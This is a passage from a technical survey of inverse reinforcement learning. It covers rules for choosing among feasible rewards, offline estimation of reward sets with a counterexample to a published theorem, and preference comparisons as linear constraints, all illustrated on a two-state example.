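The true reward $(0,0,1,0)$ and the alternative $(0,1,1,0)$, which adds a reward for moving out of state 1, are both feasible, and the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one under each. Now suppose the two actions in state 1 swap effects, so that "stay" leads to state 2 and "move" keeps the process in state 1. The best policy under the true reward is then to choose "stay" in both states, for a return of 1. Under the alternative, the best policy is to choose "move" in state 1 forever, which collects a reward of 1 at every step but has a return of zero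 under the true reward.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that every reward feasible in the original environment remains feasible in the new one, for the policy the demonstrator would follow there. They consider this assumption unavoidable in their setting, because seeing someone take an action shows that it is optimal but not how much worse the other actions would have been. The assumption is strong, and even the rewired two-state example violates it.

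*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the problem is general when the reward can also depend on the next state. Many models of behaviour depend only on the expected reward of each action, so they predict the same behaviour for two rewards that divide the same expected amount differently among the possible next states. With any such model, if the transition probabilities change at all, the data cannot guarantee that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one.

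Changing the discount factor also causes trouble if the model cannot distinguish the true reward from a shaped one. Adding the shaping term $(0,-1,1,2)$ to the true reward gives $(0,-1,2,2)$, which ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward when $\gamma=0.5$. If $\gamma$ drops to 0.25, moving and then staying is worth $-1+0.25\times2/0.75=-1/3$ under the shaped reward, so a planner remains in state 1, even though moving is still worth $1/3$ under the true reward.

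### Rules for choosing one reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, classify methods by how they account for the other feasible rewards. A best-case method picks any feasible reward and treats it as the correct one. A worst-case method looks for the policy that minimises the largest loss over the set, which is cautious and generally hard to compute. An average-case method minimises the average loss over the set.

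Among the rewards that explain the demonstrator, Ng and Russell's margin favors those that make the demonstrator's actions better than the alternatives by as much as possible. This assumes that the demonstrator avoids actions because they are much worse, and the penalty adds the assumption that few states are rewarded.

Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the return gap between the demonstrator and a baseline policy, such as one that acts uniformly at random:

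$$\max_{r\in\mathcal R(d^E)}\;r^\top(d^E-d_{\text{base}}).$$

This turns out to be another margin rule. For any feasible reward, the duality gap formula gives

$$r^\top(d^E-d_{\text{base}})=\sum_{s,a}d_{\text{base}}(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a),$$

so the rule adds up the slack at each pair, weighted by how often the baseline goes there. Ng and Russell's rule weights every state equally and counts only the next best action.

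The baseline must be worse than the demonstrator, and it must also take the actions the reward should discourage. Suppose the baseline in the two-state example is the policy that always moves. It never stays in state 1, so the objective does not depend on the reward for staying there. One solution is $(0,-1,1,-1)$, under which staying in state 1 forever is exactly as good as following the demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the solution need not be unique, and suggest also requiring positive slack at state-action pairs that no demonstrator visits. Using the uniform policy as the baseline avoids the problem here because it visits every pair.

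How the rewards are scaled also affects the answer. With the uniform policy as the baseline, $d^E-d_{\text{base}}=(-0.375,0.125,0.375,-0.125)$. If rewards may lie between −1 and 1, as Kim and colleagues assume, the solution is $(-1,1,1,-1)$. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues instead require nonnegative rewards that add up to 1. The program then puts all the reward on the largest entry of $d^E-d_{\text{base}}$ and returns $(0,0,1,0)$, so the normalisation acts as a sparsity assumption.

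Lazzati and Metelli minimise the average loss over the rewards in the set. The best possible return under $r$ does not depend on the policy, and the policy's own return is linear in $r$, so this is the same as planning with the set's average reward, or centroid. The set is unbounded, so the average requires a prior, meaning a choice of how to weight the rewards before seeing any behaviour.

The obvious prior, with all rewards between −1 and 1 equally likely, makes some kinds of demonstrator more likely than others before any data are seen. In the two-state example, a reward drawn from this prior makes staying in both states optimal with probability 5/36, or about 14%. Each of the other three deterministic policies is optimal with probability 31/108, or about 29%.

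Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by bounding $v$ and $\zeta$ instead of the reward, with a correction for how the change of variables stretches volume. This also makes the average easy to compute. The values $v$ are symmetric around zero and average out, while the penalty at each avoided action averages to the same positive number. After rescaling, the centroid is

$$\bar r(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the demonstrator takes action } a \text{ in state } s,\\0&\text{if the demonstrator visits } s \text{ but takes another action.}\end{cases}$$

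In states that the demonstrator never visits, their estimator gives every action the same reward, $1/|A|$. The formula assumes a deterministic, optimal demonstrator. It doesn't contain the transition probabilities, so recorded states and actions are enough to compute it.

Planning with this reward favours repeating the demonstrator's actions in the states where they occurred. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, the new environment reversed the direction of every arrow action, and the resulting policy still replayed the demonstrated actions as far as it could. This is the right way to generalise in some applications, for example if the demonstrator cares about how to act and not about where the actions lead. The prior is also neutral only under the original dynamics, so it may favour some policies in the new environment.

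The table applies each rule to the two-state example. The last column gives the return, under the true reward $(0,0,1,0)$, of the policy found by planning with the chosen reward after the rewiring. The best possible return is 1.

| Rule | Reward for (1, stay), (1, move), (2, stay), (2, move) | True return after rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, $0<\lambda<1$ | (−1, 0, 1, −1) | 0 or 1 (a tie) |
| Margin, $1<\lambda<2$ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
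| Gap to the uniform policy, rewards in [−1, 1] | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 |
| Gap to the uniform policy, rewards sum to 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Centroid | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |

The rules that favor sparse rewards do better here because the demonstrator's reward is sparse in this example. If it had been $(0,1,1,0)$, the demonstrations would have been identical, but after the rewiring, choosing the centroid would have yielded 2 and choosing the sparse reward only 1.

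### Choosing by a model of behaviour

Maximum-entropy methods learn more from the same demonstrations by making a stronger assumption about the demonstrator. They use the model from the first section, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Under this model, how often the demonstrator takes each action shows how much worse the other actions are, which can't be learned from an exactly optimal demonstrator.

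Suppose the two-state demonstrator follows this model with the true reward $(0,0,1,0)$. Solving the smoothed Bellman equation shows that they move out of state 1 about 59% of the time and stay in state 2 about 79% of the time. The log-odds of these choices are 0.35 and 1.35, which under the model are exactly the differences in action value. For an optimal demonstrator, we would know only that both differences are at least zero.

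The model still leaves the shaping terms undetermined. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the logarithm of the policy is always a solution, and the paper describes all the others as

$$r=\log\pi+M^\top c$$

for an arbitrary function $c$ of the state. In the example, $\log\pi$ is about $(-0.88,-0.53,-0.23,-1.58)$, which looks nothing like the true reward but produces the same behaviour. It is also the centroid that Lazzati and Metelli derive for this model.

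The paper selects one reward by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state. A linear Bellman equation then determines $c$, so an analyst can recover the reward by estimating the policy with a classifier and solving for one value function by regression. The choice of average is again an assumption. If the analyst knows that staying in state 1 and moving out of state 2 are worth nothing, the method returns $(0,0,1,0)$. If they set the average reward in each state to zero, it returns $(-0.125,0.125,0.625,-0.625)$. Both rewards give the same differences in value between any two policies, so the choice doesn't matter in the original environment, but it does matter for predictions under other dynamics or discount factors and for interpreting the reward values.

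The behavioural model is harder to check than the normalisation. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability fits the model exactly for some reward, so observed behaviour in one environment cannot refute it. If the demonstrator's variation comes from habit or inattention, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but possibly not the demonstrator's. An optimal, deterministic demonstrator does not fit the model, because $\log\pi$ is infinite for the avoided actions. The feasible-set approach, by contrast, requires no assumptions about mistakes, but it does not use the frequencies of the demonstrator's actions.

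*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also assumes that the reward is simple. Like the linear program, it describes the rewards that fit a maximum-entropy demonstrator by linear constraints on the reward and value together. It then uses sparsity or low rank to choose among them. On small grids with rewards that vary over time, the chosen rewards still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour when the dynamics changed, while those of the baseline methods did worse. As in the two-state example, such a test favours methods whose assumptions match how the experimenters built the true reward.

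Demonstrations from more than one environment are a better remedy where they are available, because a shaping term for one environment is usually not a shaping term for another. In the two-state example, only constants are shaping terms both before and after the rewiring, so observing a maximum-entropy demonstrator in both environments determines the reward up to an additive constant.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an algorithm that chooses the environment for each new demonstration. It first cycles through the available environments, then picks the one where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. After $n$ rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. Other environments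 may have a further error that more rounds cannot remove. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model with a known level of randomness.

An exactly optimal demonstrator reveals less in the second environment, though still something. After the rewiring, they would press "stay" in state 1, which adds the condition

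$$r(1,\text{move})\le\frac{r(1,\text{stay})+r(2,\text{stay})}{2}.$$

This excludes the misleading reward $(0,1,1,0)$. The zero reward satisfies it, as it satisfies every condition of this kind.

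## Estimating the reward set from demonstrations alone

The feasible reward set depends on the demonstrator's occupancy measure $d^E$ and on the transition probabilities. An offline learner knows neither and has to estimate both from the same demonstrations. This is hard because an action is best only in comparison with the alternatives, and a good demonstrator seldom takes the alternatives, so the demonstrations contain little data on the states they lead to.

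### An empirical polyhedron

Kim and colleagues start from $N$ independent trajectories of $H$ steps each, all generated by the demonstrator's policy. If $N_h(s,a)$ of the trajectories are at the pair $(s,a)$ at step $h$, the estimated occupancy measure is

$$\hat d^E(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\frac1N\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h N_h(s,a).$$

Counting triples $(s,a,s')$ with the same weights gives $\hat d'(s,a,s')$, the discounted frequency of each recorded transition. The estimates $\hat d^E$ add up to $1-\gamma^H$ instead of 1, because the recording stops after $H$ steps. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $H=20$, the missing share is 36%.

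These estimates go into the scaled program from the section on density ratios, with the demonstrator's own occupancy measure as the data distribution. The unknown reward enters through $u(s,a)=r(s,a)\,\hat d^E(s,a)$, and the dynamics enter through the matrix $K_{\mathcal D}$, which gives the net flow out of each state $s'$ for a density ratio $w$:

$$(K_{\mathcal D}w)(s')=\sum_a w(s',a)\,\hat d^E(s',a)-\gamma\sum_{s,a}w(s,a)\,\hat d'(s,a,s').$$

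As before, sampling error would make the true solution infeasible, so the learner allows the flow constraint a total violation of $\epsilon_x$.

The demonstrator's density ratio with respect to itself is 1 at every visited pair, so its reward in this program is simply the sum of $u$. The demonstrator is within $\epsilon_g$ of optimal if some $v$ satisfies the other half of the optimality conditions:

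$$K_{\mathcal D}^\top v\ge u,\qquad (1-\gamma)\mu_0^\top v+\epsilon_x\max_s|v(s)|-\sum_{s,a}u(s,a)\le\epsilon_g,\qquad -\hat d^E\le u\le\hat d^E.$$

The first condition is the Bellman inequality at the recorded pairs. The second bounds the duality gap, and it includes a term with $\epsilon_x$ because relaxing a constraint by $\epsilon_x$ adds a penalty on the size of its multiplier. The third keeps rewards between −1 and 1. All three are linear in $u$ and $v$ once one extra variable replaces the maximum, so the estimated reward set is a polyhedron. Kim and colleagues use a separate multiplier for each of the $2^{|S|}$ sign patterns, but the form above is equivalent and needs only $|S|+1$ variables besides $u$.

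Dividing $u$ by $\hat d^E$ recovers the reward. At pairs without data, Kim and colleagues set the reward to zero. If $u$ and $v$ are linear combinations of $k$ features, the problem remains a linear program and has only about $k$ unknowns.

### The guarantee

The main theorem of Kim and colleagues compares the demonstrator with a set of rival occupancy measures. The set $D_B$ contains every $d$ that satisfies the flow constraint and whose density ratio $w=d/d^E$ is at most $B$, where $w$ counts as zero at pairs the demonstrator never visits. The slack has to be

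$$\epsilon_x=B(1+\gamma)\left[\gamma^H+(1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\frac{2|S||A|}{N}\ln\frac{2N_x}{\delta}}\,\right],$$

where $N_x=2^{|S|}$ is the number of sign patterns. For a reward $r$ in the polyhedron, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-3\delta$

$$r^\top d^E\ge r^\top d-\epsilon\quad\text{for every } d\in D_B,$$

$$\epsilon=\epsilon_g+(1+B)\gamma^H+(1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\frac2N\ln\frac1\delta}+B(1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\frac{2|S||A|}{N}\ln\frac2\delta}.$$

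The first term is the chosen limit on the duality gap. The second is the error from truncating the trajectories, and only longer trajectories reduce it. The third comes from estimating the demonstrator's own reward, and the fourth from estimating the reward of every rival at once. The fourth normally dominates the sampling error, so the rate is of order $B\sqrt{|S||A|/N}$.

The proof first shows that the slack is large enough: with high probability, the density ratio $w$ of every rival satisfies the relaxed flow constraint. Three steps then connect the demonstrator's reward to the rival's:

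$$r^\top d^E\;\approx\;\sum_{s,a}u(s,a)\;\ge\;u^\top w-\epsilon_g\;\approx\;r^\top d-\epsilon_g.$$

Step one replaces the demonstrator's true reward by its recorded reward. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to fall from its mean. Step two is weak duality in the empirical program. Written out, it is

$$\sum_{s,a}u(s,a)\ge(1-\gamma)\mu_0^\top v+\epsilon_x\max_s|v(s)|-\epsilon_g\ge w^\top K_{\mathcal D}^\top v-\epsilon_g\ge w^\top u-\epsilon_g.$$

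The first inequality is the bound on the duality gap. The second holds because $w$ violates the flow constraint by at most $\epsilon_x$, and the third is the Bellman inequality multiplied by $w\ge0$. Step three uses Hoeffding's inequality again to go from the rival's estimated reward to its true reward.

There is a flaw in steps one and three. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a reward fixed in advance, but the learner chooses $r$ after seeing the data and could pick one that fits the noise. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, use an argument that repairs this. For rewards between −1 and 1, the error $r^\top(\hat d^E-d^E)$ is linear in $r$, so it is largest at a reward whose entries are all −1 or 1. There are $2^{|S||A|}$ such rewards, and it is enough to apply Hoeffding's inequality to each one and add up the failure probabilities. This replaces the third term of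 $\epsilon$ by

$$(1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\frac{2|S||A|}{N}\ln\frac2\delta}.$$

The same bound repairs step three, because every product $r(s,a)\,w(s,a)$ lies between $-B$ and $B$. The rate does not change.

Kim and colleagues also assert, without proving it, that $D_B$ has at most $2^{|S||A|}$ corners. The proof doesn't need this bound either. The estimation error in the flow constraint is linear in $w$, so one can bound it over the whole box of weights between 0 and $B$, which has exactly $2^{|S||A|}$ corners.

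### Rivals that leave the data

A more serious problem is that the theorem is false as stated, because the definition of $D_B$ allows $d$ to put mass where the data have none. The proof uses the identities $Kw=Md$ and $u^\top w=r^\top d$, with exact averages in $K$ and $u$. These identities fail for such a $d$, as explained in the section on density ratios. The following counterexample is not in the paper.

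Take the two-state example, where $\gamma=0.5$ and the demonstrator moves out of state 1 and then stays in state 2, so $d^E=(0,0.5,0.5,0)$. Let the reward be −1 at the two visited pairs and 0 at the other two. With $v=(-2,-2)$, both Bellman inequalities at visited pairs hold with equality:

$$-2-0.5\times(-2)=-1.$$

The primal objective is $0.5\times(-2)=-1$, which equals the demonstrator's reward, so the duality gap is zero. The reward therefore meets all the constraints, even with perfect data. But the policy that always stays in state 1 earns 0, more than the demonstrator's −1. That policy belongs to $D_B$ for every $B$, because it never visits a pair that the demonstrator visits, and its density ratio counts as zero everywhere.

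This also holds with finite samples. With the theorem's slack, the polyhedron contains the same reward as long as $\epsilon_g\ge2\epsilon_x$. As $N$ and $H$ grow, $\epsilon_x$, a matching $\epsilon_g$ and the theorem's error bound $\epsilon$ all go to zero, but the demonstrator still loses 1 per step under this reward.

Nor is this reward a rare exception. In the example, every choice of rewards between −1 and 1 at the two visited pairs satisfies the exact constraints, since one can always solve for a $v$ with no slack. By the inequalities in the previous section, the demonstrator is optimal only if

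$$r(1,\text{move})+r(2,\text{stay})\ge0\quad\text{and}\quad r(1,\text{move})\le3\,r(2,\text{stay}).$$

These hold for exactly one third of the choices.

Admitting only rivals that stay on the demonstrator's state-action pairs makes the theorem true, given the repairs above, but much weaker. If the demonstrator takes a single action in each state, any such rival must copy the demonstrator from the first step. The corrected $D_B$ then contains only $d^E$, and the theorem holds trivially for any reward. The theorem is informative only when the demonstrator varies its actions, and then only about the actions it uses. Kim and colleagues remark that choosing $B$ as large as one over the smallest positive entry of $d^E$ makes the demonstrator nearly optimal among all policies, but this also requires the demonstrator to visit every pair that any policy can reach.

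The rule for choosing a reward from the set can avoid the bad ones. In the two-state example, maximising the gap to the uniform policy gives $(0,1,1,0)$, under which the demonstrator is optimal. However, the theorem covers every reward in the polyhedron, regardless of which rule is used.

### What the tolerance controls

The theorem bounds how badly a reward in the estimated set can explain the demonstrator, but it does not show that the set contains the true reward. Whether the true reward is in the set depends on $\epsilon_g$.

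To see how, let $\zeta=K_{\mathcal D}^\top v-u$ be the slack at the recorded pairs and suppose that all trajectories start in the same state. Along each trajectory, the state reached at one step is the starting point of the next, so nearly everything in the empirical flow constraint cancels. The duality gap becomes

$$\epsilon_x\max_s|v(s)|+\sum_{s,a}\zeta(s,a)+(1-\gamma)\gamma^H\,\bar v_H,$$

where $\bar v_H$ is the average value of the last recorded states. The theorem's $\epsilon_x$ is large enough for the first term to outweigh the last. If $\epsilon_g=0$, both $v$ and $\zeta$ must therefore be zero, and only the zero reward remains. Kim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which a smaller $\epsilon_g$ gives a stronger guarantee but may lead to trivial solutions.

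When $\epsilon_g$ is above zero, the set contains the true reward or a scaled-down copy of it, since multiplying $u$ and $v$ by a small enough positive number satisfies any positive tolerance. Scaling down a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged but makes an additive error bound less informative. Suppose the two-state data consist of 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps, with $B=2$ and $\delta=0.1$. Then $\epsilon_x$ is about 0.18. The true reward $(0,0,1,0)$ has a largest value of 2, so it is in the set only if $\epsilon_g$ is at least 0.36. If $\epsilon_g=1/\sqrt N=0.01$, in line with the rate, the reward must be scaled down by a factor of 36. The best and worst policies then differ by only 0.014 per step, while the theorem allows an error of 0.13.

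### The experiment

Kim and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated processes with 10 states, 2 actions and $\gamma=0.95$. The true reward was 1 for the first action and 0.9 for the second in every state, so the best policy always takes the first. Each trajectory had 20 steps. For each sample size, they ran 200 experiments with new transition probabilities. They measured error as the total absolute difference between the occupancy measures of the optimal policies under the true and learned rewards. This error is 0 if the two measures coincide and at most 2.

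The linear program chose the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrator and the uniform policy. Two thirds of its trajectories came from the demonstrator and one third from the uniform policy. It generally had lower error than the offline likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues. It did better with $\epsilon_g=0.001/\sqrt N$ than with ten times that tolerance, and adding preference comparisons improved it further.

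The offline problem is hard when the data miss some state-action pairs, and the test does not include this case. The demonstrator took the better action with probability 0.52 and the worse one with probability 0.48, so the data covered every pair and the gap in the theorem could not appear. A demonstrator who nearly always took the better action would have been a harder and more typical case.

The result is also hard to attribute to the linear program's not needing a behavioural model, which is the main argument for using it. In the softmax model of the first section, which Kang presents as the basis of such likelihood methods, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference in their values. Here the rewards are the same in every state, so the difference is exactly 0.1, and the model predicts that the demonstrator takes the better action with probability 0.525. The actual probability was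 0.52, so the model was almost correct. The advantage more likely comes from the extra uniform-policy trajectories, which the linear program uses as examples of worse behaviour and the likelihood method does not use.

The theorem does not explain the result either. Kim and colleagues set $B=100$, and with $H=20$ the truncation term alone is $101\times0.95^{20}\approx36$, although no policy can lose more than 2 per step. Getting the truncation term and the main sampling term down to 0.05 each, with $\delta=0.1$, would take about 480 million trajectories of 149 steps. The tolerance $\epsilon_g$, which was never above 0.01, also excludes the true reward at full size, because mixing lowers the demonstrator's reward by 0.048 per step.

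### Penalising what the data do not show

Another way to handle unvisited pairs is to lower their estimated reward. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, do this for tabular processes with a fixed number of steps $H$. They write every feasible reward in the form $r=M^\top v-\zeta$ from the previous section, with a separate value function (their $V$) and slack (their $A$) for each step. Their algorithm replaces the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's policy with estimates, then subtracts a penalty $b_h(s,a)$ from the reward. The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits and is largest, of order $H$, at pairs without data.

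With high probability, the penalty exceeds the estimation error everywhere, so the estimated reward $\hat r$ is never above the reward $r$ it stands for. To see why this matters, let $\pi^*$ be optimal under $r$ and $\hat\pi$ optimal under $\hat r$, and suppose the two rewards give $\pi^*$ nearly the same return, with an error of at most $\epsilon$. Then

$$J_r(\pi^*)\le J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)+\epsilon\le J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)+\epsilon\le J_r(\hat\pi)+\epsilon.$$

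The last inequality holds because $\hat r\le r$. Planning with the estimate therefore loses at most $\epsilon$, and the estimate has to be accurate only along one good policy. Unlike in the counterexample above, the estimate does not lead a planner to prefer an untried pair. The same argument supports pessimism in offline policy learning, but here it applies to all feasible rewards at once.

Zhao and colleagues measure the error by fixing $V$ and $A$, comparing the estimated reward with the true one, and taking the average difference in value over the states that an evaluation policy visits. They then take the largest such difference over all $V$ and $A$. If the data cover the evaluation policy with an average density ratio of $C$, the number of trajectories needed is of order

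$$\frac{H^4|S|^2C}{\epsilon^2}$$

for small $\epsilon$, up to logarithms. When all the data come from the demonstrator and the evaluation policy is the demonstrator's own, this falls to $H^3|S|^2/\epsilon^2$. They also prove that no algorithm can need fewer than about $H^2|S|C\min\{|S|,|A|\}/\epsilon^2$ trajectories in the worst case, so the dependence on the number of states is right when there are at least as many actions as states.

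Part of the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of $V$ at the next state, which is not linear in $V$. Kim and colleagues point out that this makes the estimated reward set non-convex, so one cannot search it with a linear program or add linear constraints to it.

### Rewards that are certainly or possibly feasible

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, argue that the feasible set is the wrong target when the data are incomplete, because it depends on transition probabilities at unvisited state-action pairs, which even infinitely many demonstrations leave unknown. They replace it with two sets that the data determine. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal under every transition model consistent with the data, and the super-feasible set contains those that do so under at least one such model. The true feasible set lies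 between the two, and no learnable sets bound it more tightly.

The table shows this for four rewards in the two-state example, when the data come only from the demonstrator. The entries are in the order (1, stay), (1, move), (2, stay), (2, move).

| Reward | Truly feasible | In the sub-feasible set | In the super-feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| (0.4, 0, 1, 0) | yes | no | yes |
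| (0.8, 1, 0, −1) | no | no | yes |
| (0, −1, −1, 0) | no | no | no |

The second reward is not certain to be feasible because the data don't rule out that the action "stay" leads from state 1 to state 2. Staying would then be worth $0.4+0.5\times2=1.4$, more than the demonstrator's value of 1. The last reward is the counterexample to Kim and colleagues' theorem. This approach rejects it because no transition model makes the demonstrator optimal under it.

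Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms. The first, IRLO, inserts estimated transition probabilities into the two definitions. The second, PIRLO, also allows for sampling error by considering every transition model close to the estimate, which shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one. With high probability, PIRLO's inner set then contains only truly feasible rewards, and its outer set contains all of the truly feasible rewards. Both algorithms test a candidate reward rather than list the members of each set. They compute upper and lower bounds on the candidate's action values, in a time that grows with $H|S|^2|A|$, times a logarithm for PIRLO. PIRLO can be used to check the output of another method, and Lazzati and colleagues used it to check some easily interpretable rewards with data on highway driving.

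The distance between two rewards is the average absolute difference over the data plus the largest difference at pairs without data, all divided by the size of the larger reward. The error of an estimated set is the largest distance from a reward in either the estimated or the true set to the nearest reward in the other. With demonstrations only, IRLO needs at most on the order of $H^4|S|^2/\epsilon^2$ trajectories, plus enough to see every pair that the demonstrator visits. PIRLO's guarantee of inclusion adds a term to this bound that grows like $H^6$ and is inversely proportional to the smallest frequency with which the data cover one of the demonstrator's pairs.

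| | Kim and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Lazzati and colleagues (IRLO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvisited pairs | reward set to 0 | largest penalty | all possible transitions considered |
| Result | polyhedron | one reward for each $V$ and $A$ | test for a given reward |
| Error measure | demonstrator's loss to covered rivals, per step | difference in value along a policy | distance between reward sets |
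| Trajectories, demonstrations only | $B^2\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/\epsilon^2$, with $H$ long enough | $H^3\lvert S\rvert^2/\epsilon^2$ | $H^4\lvert S\rvert^2/\epsilon^2$ |

All three have the usual $\epsilon^{-2}$ rate, but the other factors are not comparable because the errors measure different things. An estimate that contains only the zero reward has no error under Kim and colleagues' measure.

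The sub-feasible set can also exclude the true reward. Lazzati and colleagues prove that with data from a deterministic demonstrator alone, every reward in this set gives the demonstrator's action the highest immediate reward in each visited state. In the machine example from the first section, the operator repairs a worn machine for a reward of 0, although running it would give 0.2. The operator's log has no record of what happens when a worn machine is run. If running restored the machine, it would be worth $0.2+0.5\times4/3\approx0.87$ under the true reward, against 2/3 for repairing, so the true reward is not in the sub-feasible set. The rewards that remain all give repair the highest immediate reward when the machine is worn, and planning with them does little more than copy the operator. Data from someone who sometimes runs a worn machine would show that it stays worn, which would bring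 the true reward back into the set.

### From membership to a score

Lazzati and colleagues (2025) prove that in large state spaces no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently without further assumptions, even in a linear MDP. Instead of estimating the set, they score each candidate reward by the demonstrator's loss under it, $J^*(r)-J^E(r)$, where $J^*(r)$ is the best possible return and $J^E(r)$ is the demonstrator's. A feasible reward scores zero. The score is also the smallest duality gap possible for that reward, up to a factor of $1-\gamma$ in the discounted case, so a threshold on it plays the same role as Kim and colleagues' $\epsilon_g$.

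Estimating the score takes two separate estimates. An average over the demonstrations gives $J^E(r)$. For a finite list of $m$ rewards,

$$\frac{2H^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{4m}{\delta}$$

trajectories are enough for this part, and for all rewards at once the sufficient number is $2|S||A|H^3\ln(4/\delta)/\epsilon^2$. With 20 steps, 20 state-action pairs, $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, testing ten rewards takes about 5,300 trajectories, and covering all rewards takes about 1.4 million. An analyst with a few hypotheses about what drives a demonstrator is therefore much better off testing those than estimating everything.

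The other estimate, $J^*(r)$, requires the transition probabilities. If the learner can explore, Lazzati and colleagues' method works in linear MDPs with a number of trajectories that does not depend on the number of states. Without exploration, they again need versions of the score that account for what the data do not show. Their offline algorithm requires on the order of $H^4|S|/(d_{\min}\epsilon^2)$ trajectories, where $d_{\min}$ reflects how well the data cover the environment. It works only for tabular problems, because it defines coverage for individual state-action pairs, and this definition has no counterpart for features.

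In 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues adapted the linear program to neural networks. Their loss penalises violations of the Bellman inequalities only at recorded pairs, which they call a support-limited relaxation. With demonstrations from the two-state example alone, a reward of 0 at the visited pairs and 1 at the others still satisfies both constraints, with $v=0$. Their two rules from the previous section discourage such rewards. Maximising the gap to a uniform baseline policy avoids this reward because its gap is as low as possible. Requiring positive slack at unvisited pairs also helps, but the learner can't compute that slack offline without assuming something about where those pairs lead.

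## Preference comparisons as linear constraints

Demonstrations alone never rule out the zero reward, but a comparison can, because an evaluator's preference for one trajectory over another implies that the trajectories' rewards differ. Kim and colleagues add comparisons to the linear program as inequalities, without modeling how evaluators make mistakes.

### One inequality per comparison

For a trajectory $\tau$ of $H$ steps, let $\psi_\tau$ be the vector of discounted visit counts. Its entry for a state-action pair is the sum of $\gamma^h$ over the steps $h$ at which $\tau$ visits that pair.

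The trajectory's discounted reward is $r^\top\psi_\tau$, which is linear in $r$. If the evaluator prefers $\tau^+$ to $\tau^-$, the reward should therefore satisfy

$$r^\top(\psi_{\tau^-}-\psi_{\tau^+})\le\epsilon_r.$$

A positive slack $\epsilon_r$ allows the reward to contradict the evaluator by a limited amount, and a negative one requires the reward to agree with the evaluator by a strict margin. The preference polyhedron $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{HF}}(\epsilon_r)$ is the set of rewards between −1 and 1 that satisfy this inequality for every recorded comparison.

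In the two-state example, where $\gamma=0.5$ and the process starts in state 1, suppose that the evaluator prefers "move, stay" to "stay, stay" and that we require a margin of 0.1. The visit counts are $(0,1,0.5,0)$ and $(1.5,0,0,0)$, so the constraint is

$$r(1,\text{move})+0.5\,r(2,\text{stay})\;\ge\;1.5\,r(1,\text{stay})+0.1.$$

The zero reward fails, since 0 is less than 0.1. A constant reward of $k$ gives $1.5k\ge1.5k+0.1$, so it fails too.

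Some degenerate rewards still satisfy the constraint. Under $(0,0.5,-0.5,-1)$, every policy that starts in state 1 has a return of zero, yet the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.1. Moving gains 0.5 immediately and loses it over all the later steps in state 2, but the comparison includes only the first two steps. If we compare four-step trajectories instead (moving once and then staying, against always staying), the same margin excludes every degenerate reward between −1 and 1. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing demonstrators instead of individual trajectories. Their constraint, $r^\top(d_i-d_j)\ge\epsilon_{ij}$, uses occupancy measures, which have no cut-off. A degenerate reward gives both demonstrators the same return, so any positive margin excludes it.

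An evaluator may also say how strong a preference is. In Kim and colleagues' continuous version, the evaluator gives a number $y$ between −1 and 1, and the preferred trajectory must be better by at least $c|y|-\epsilon_r$, where $c$ is a scale that the user chooses. The constraint is still linear because $y$ is data.

Margins of this kind predate the linear program for offline data. Maximum margin planning, a 2006 imitation learning method, required the demonstrator's policy to outperform every other policy by a margin.

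### Combining comparisons with demonstrations

Kim and colleagues combine demonstrations with comparisons by looking for a reward in the preference polyhedron that also satisfies the demonstration constraints of the previous section, where $u(s,a)=r(s,a)\,\hat d^E(s,a)$ links the reward to those constraints. The feasible set is again a polyhedron. At a state-action pair that no demonstration visits, $u$ is zero whatever the reward is, so only the comparisons restrict the reward there.

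This removes the counterexample to their theorem on demonstrations. In that example, the reward was −1 at both state-action pairs the demonstrator visits, and staying in state 1 forever was better. The comparison above rules out this reward because the left side is −1.5 and the right side is at least −1.4 for any permitted $r(1,\text{stay})$.

One comparison may not be enough. The reward $(0,1,0,1)$ satisfies both the demonstration constraints and the comparison, but under this reward, moving at every step earns 1 per step, while the demonstrator earns only 0.5. Neither dataset contains a move out of state 2. If the evaluator also preferred "move, stay" to "move, move", that second comparison would exclude this reward.

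### A bandit that misleads maximum likelihood

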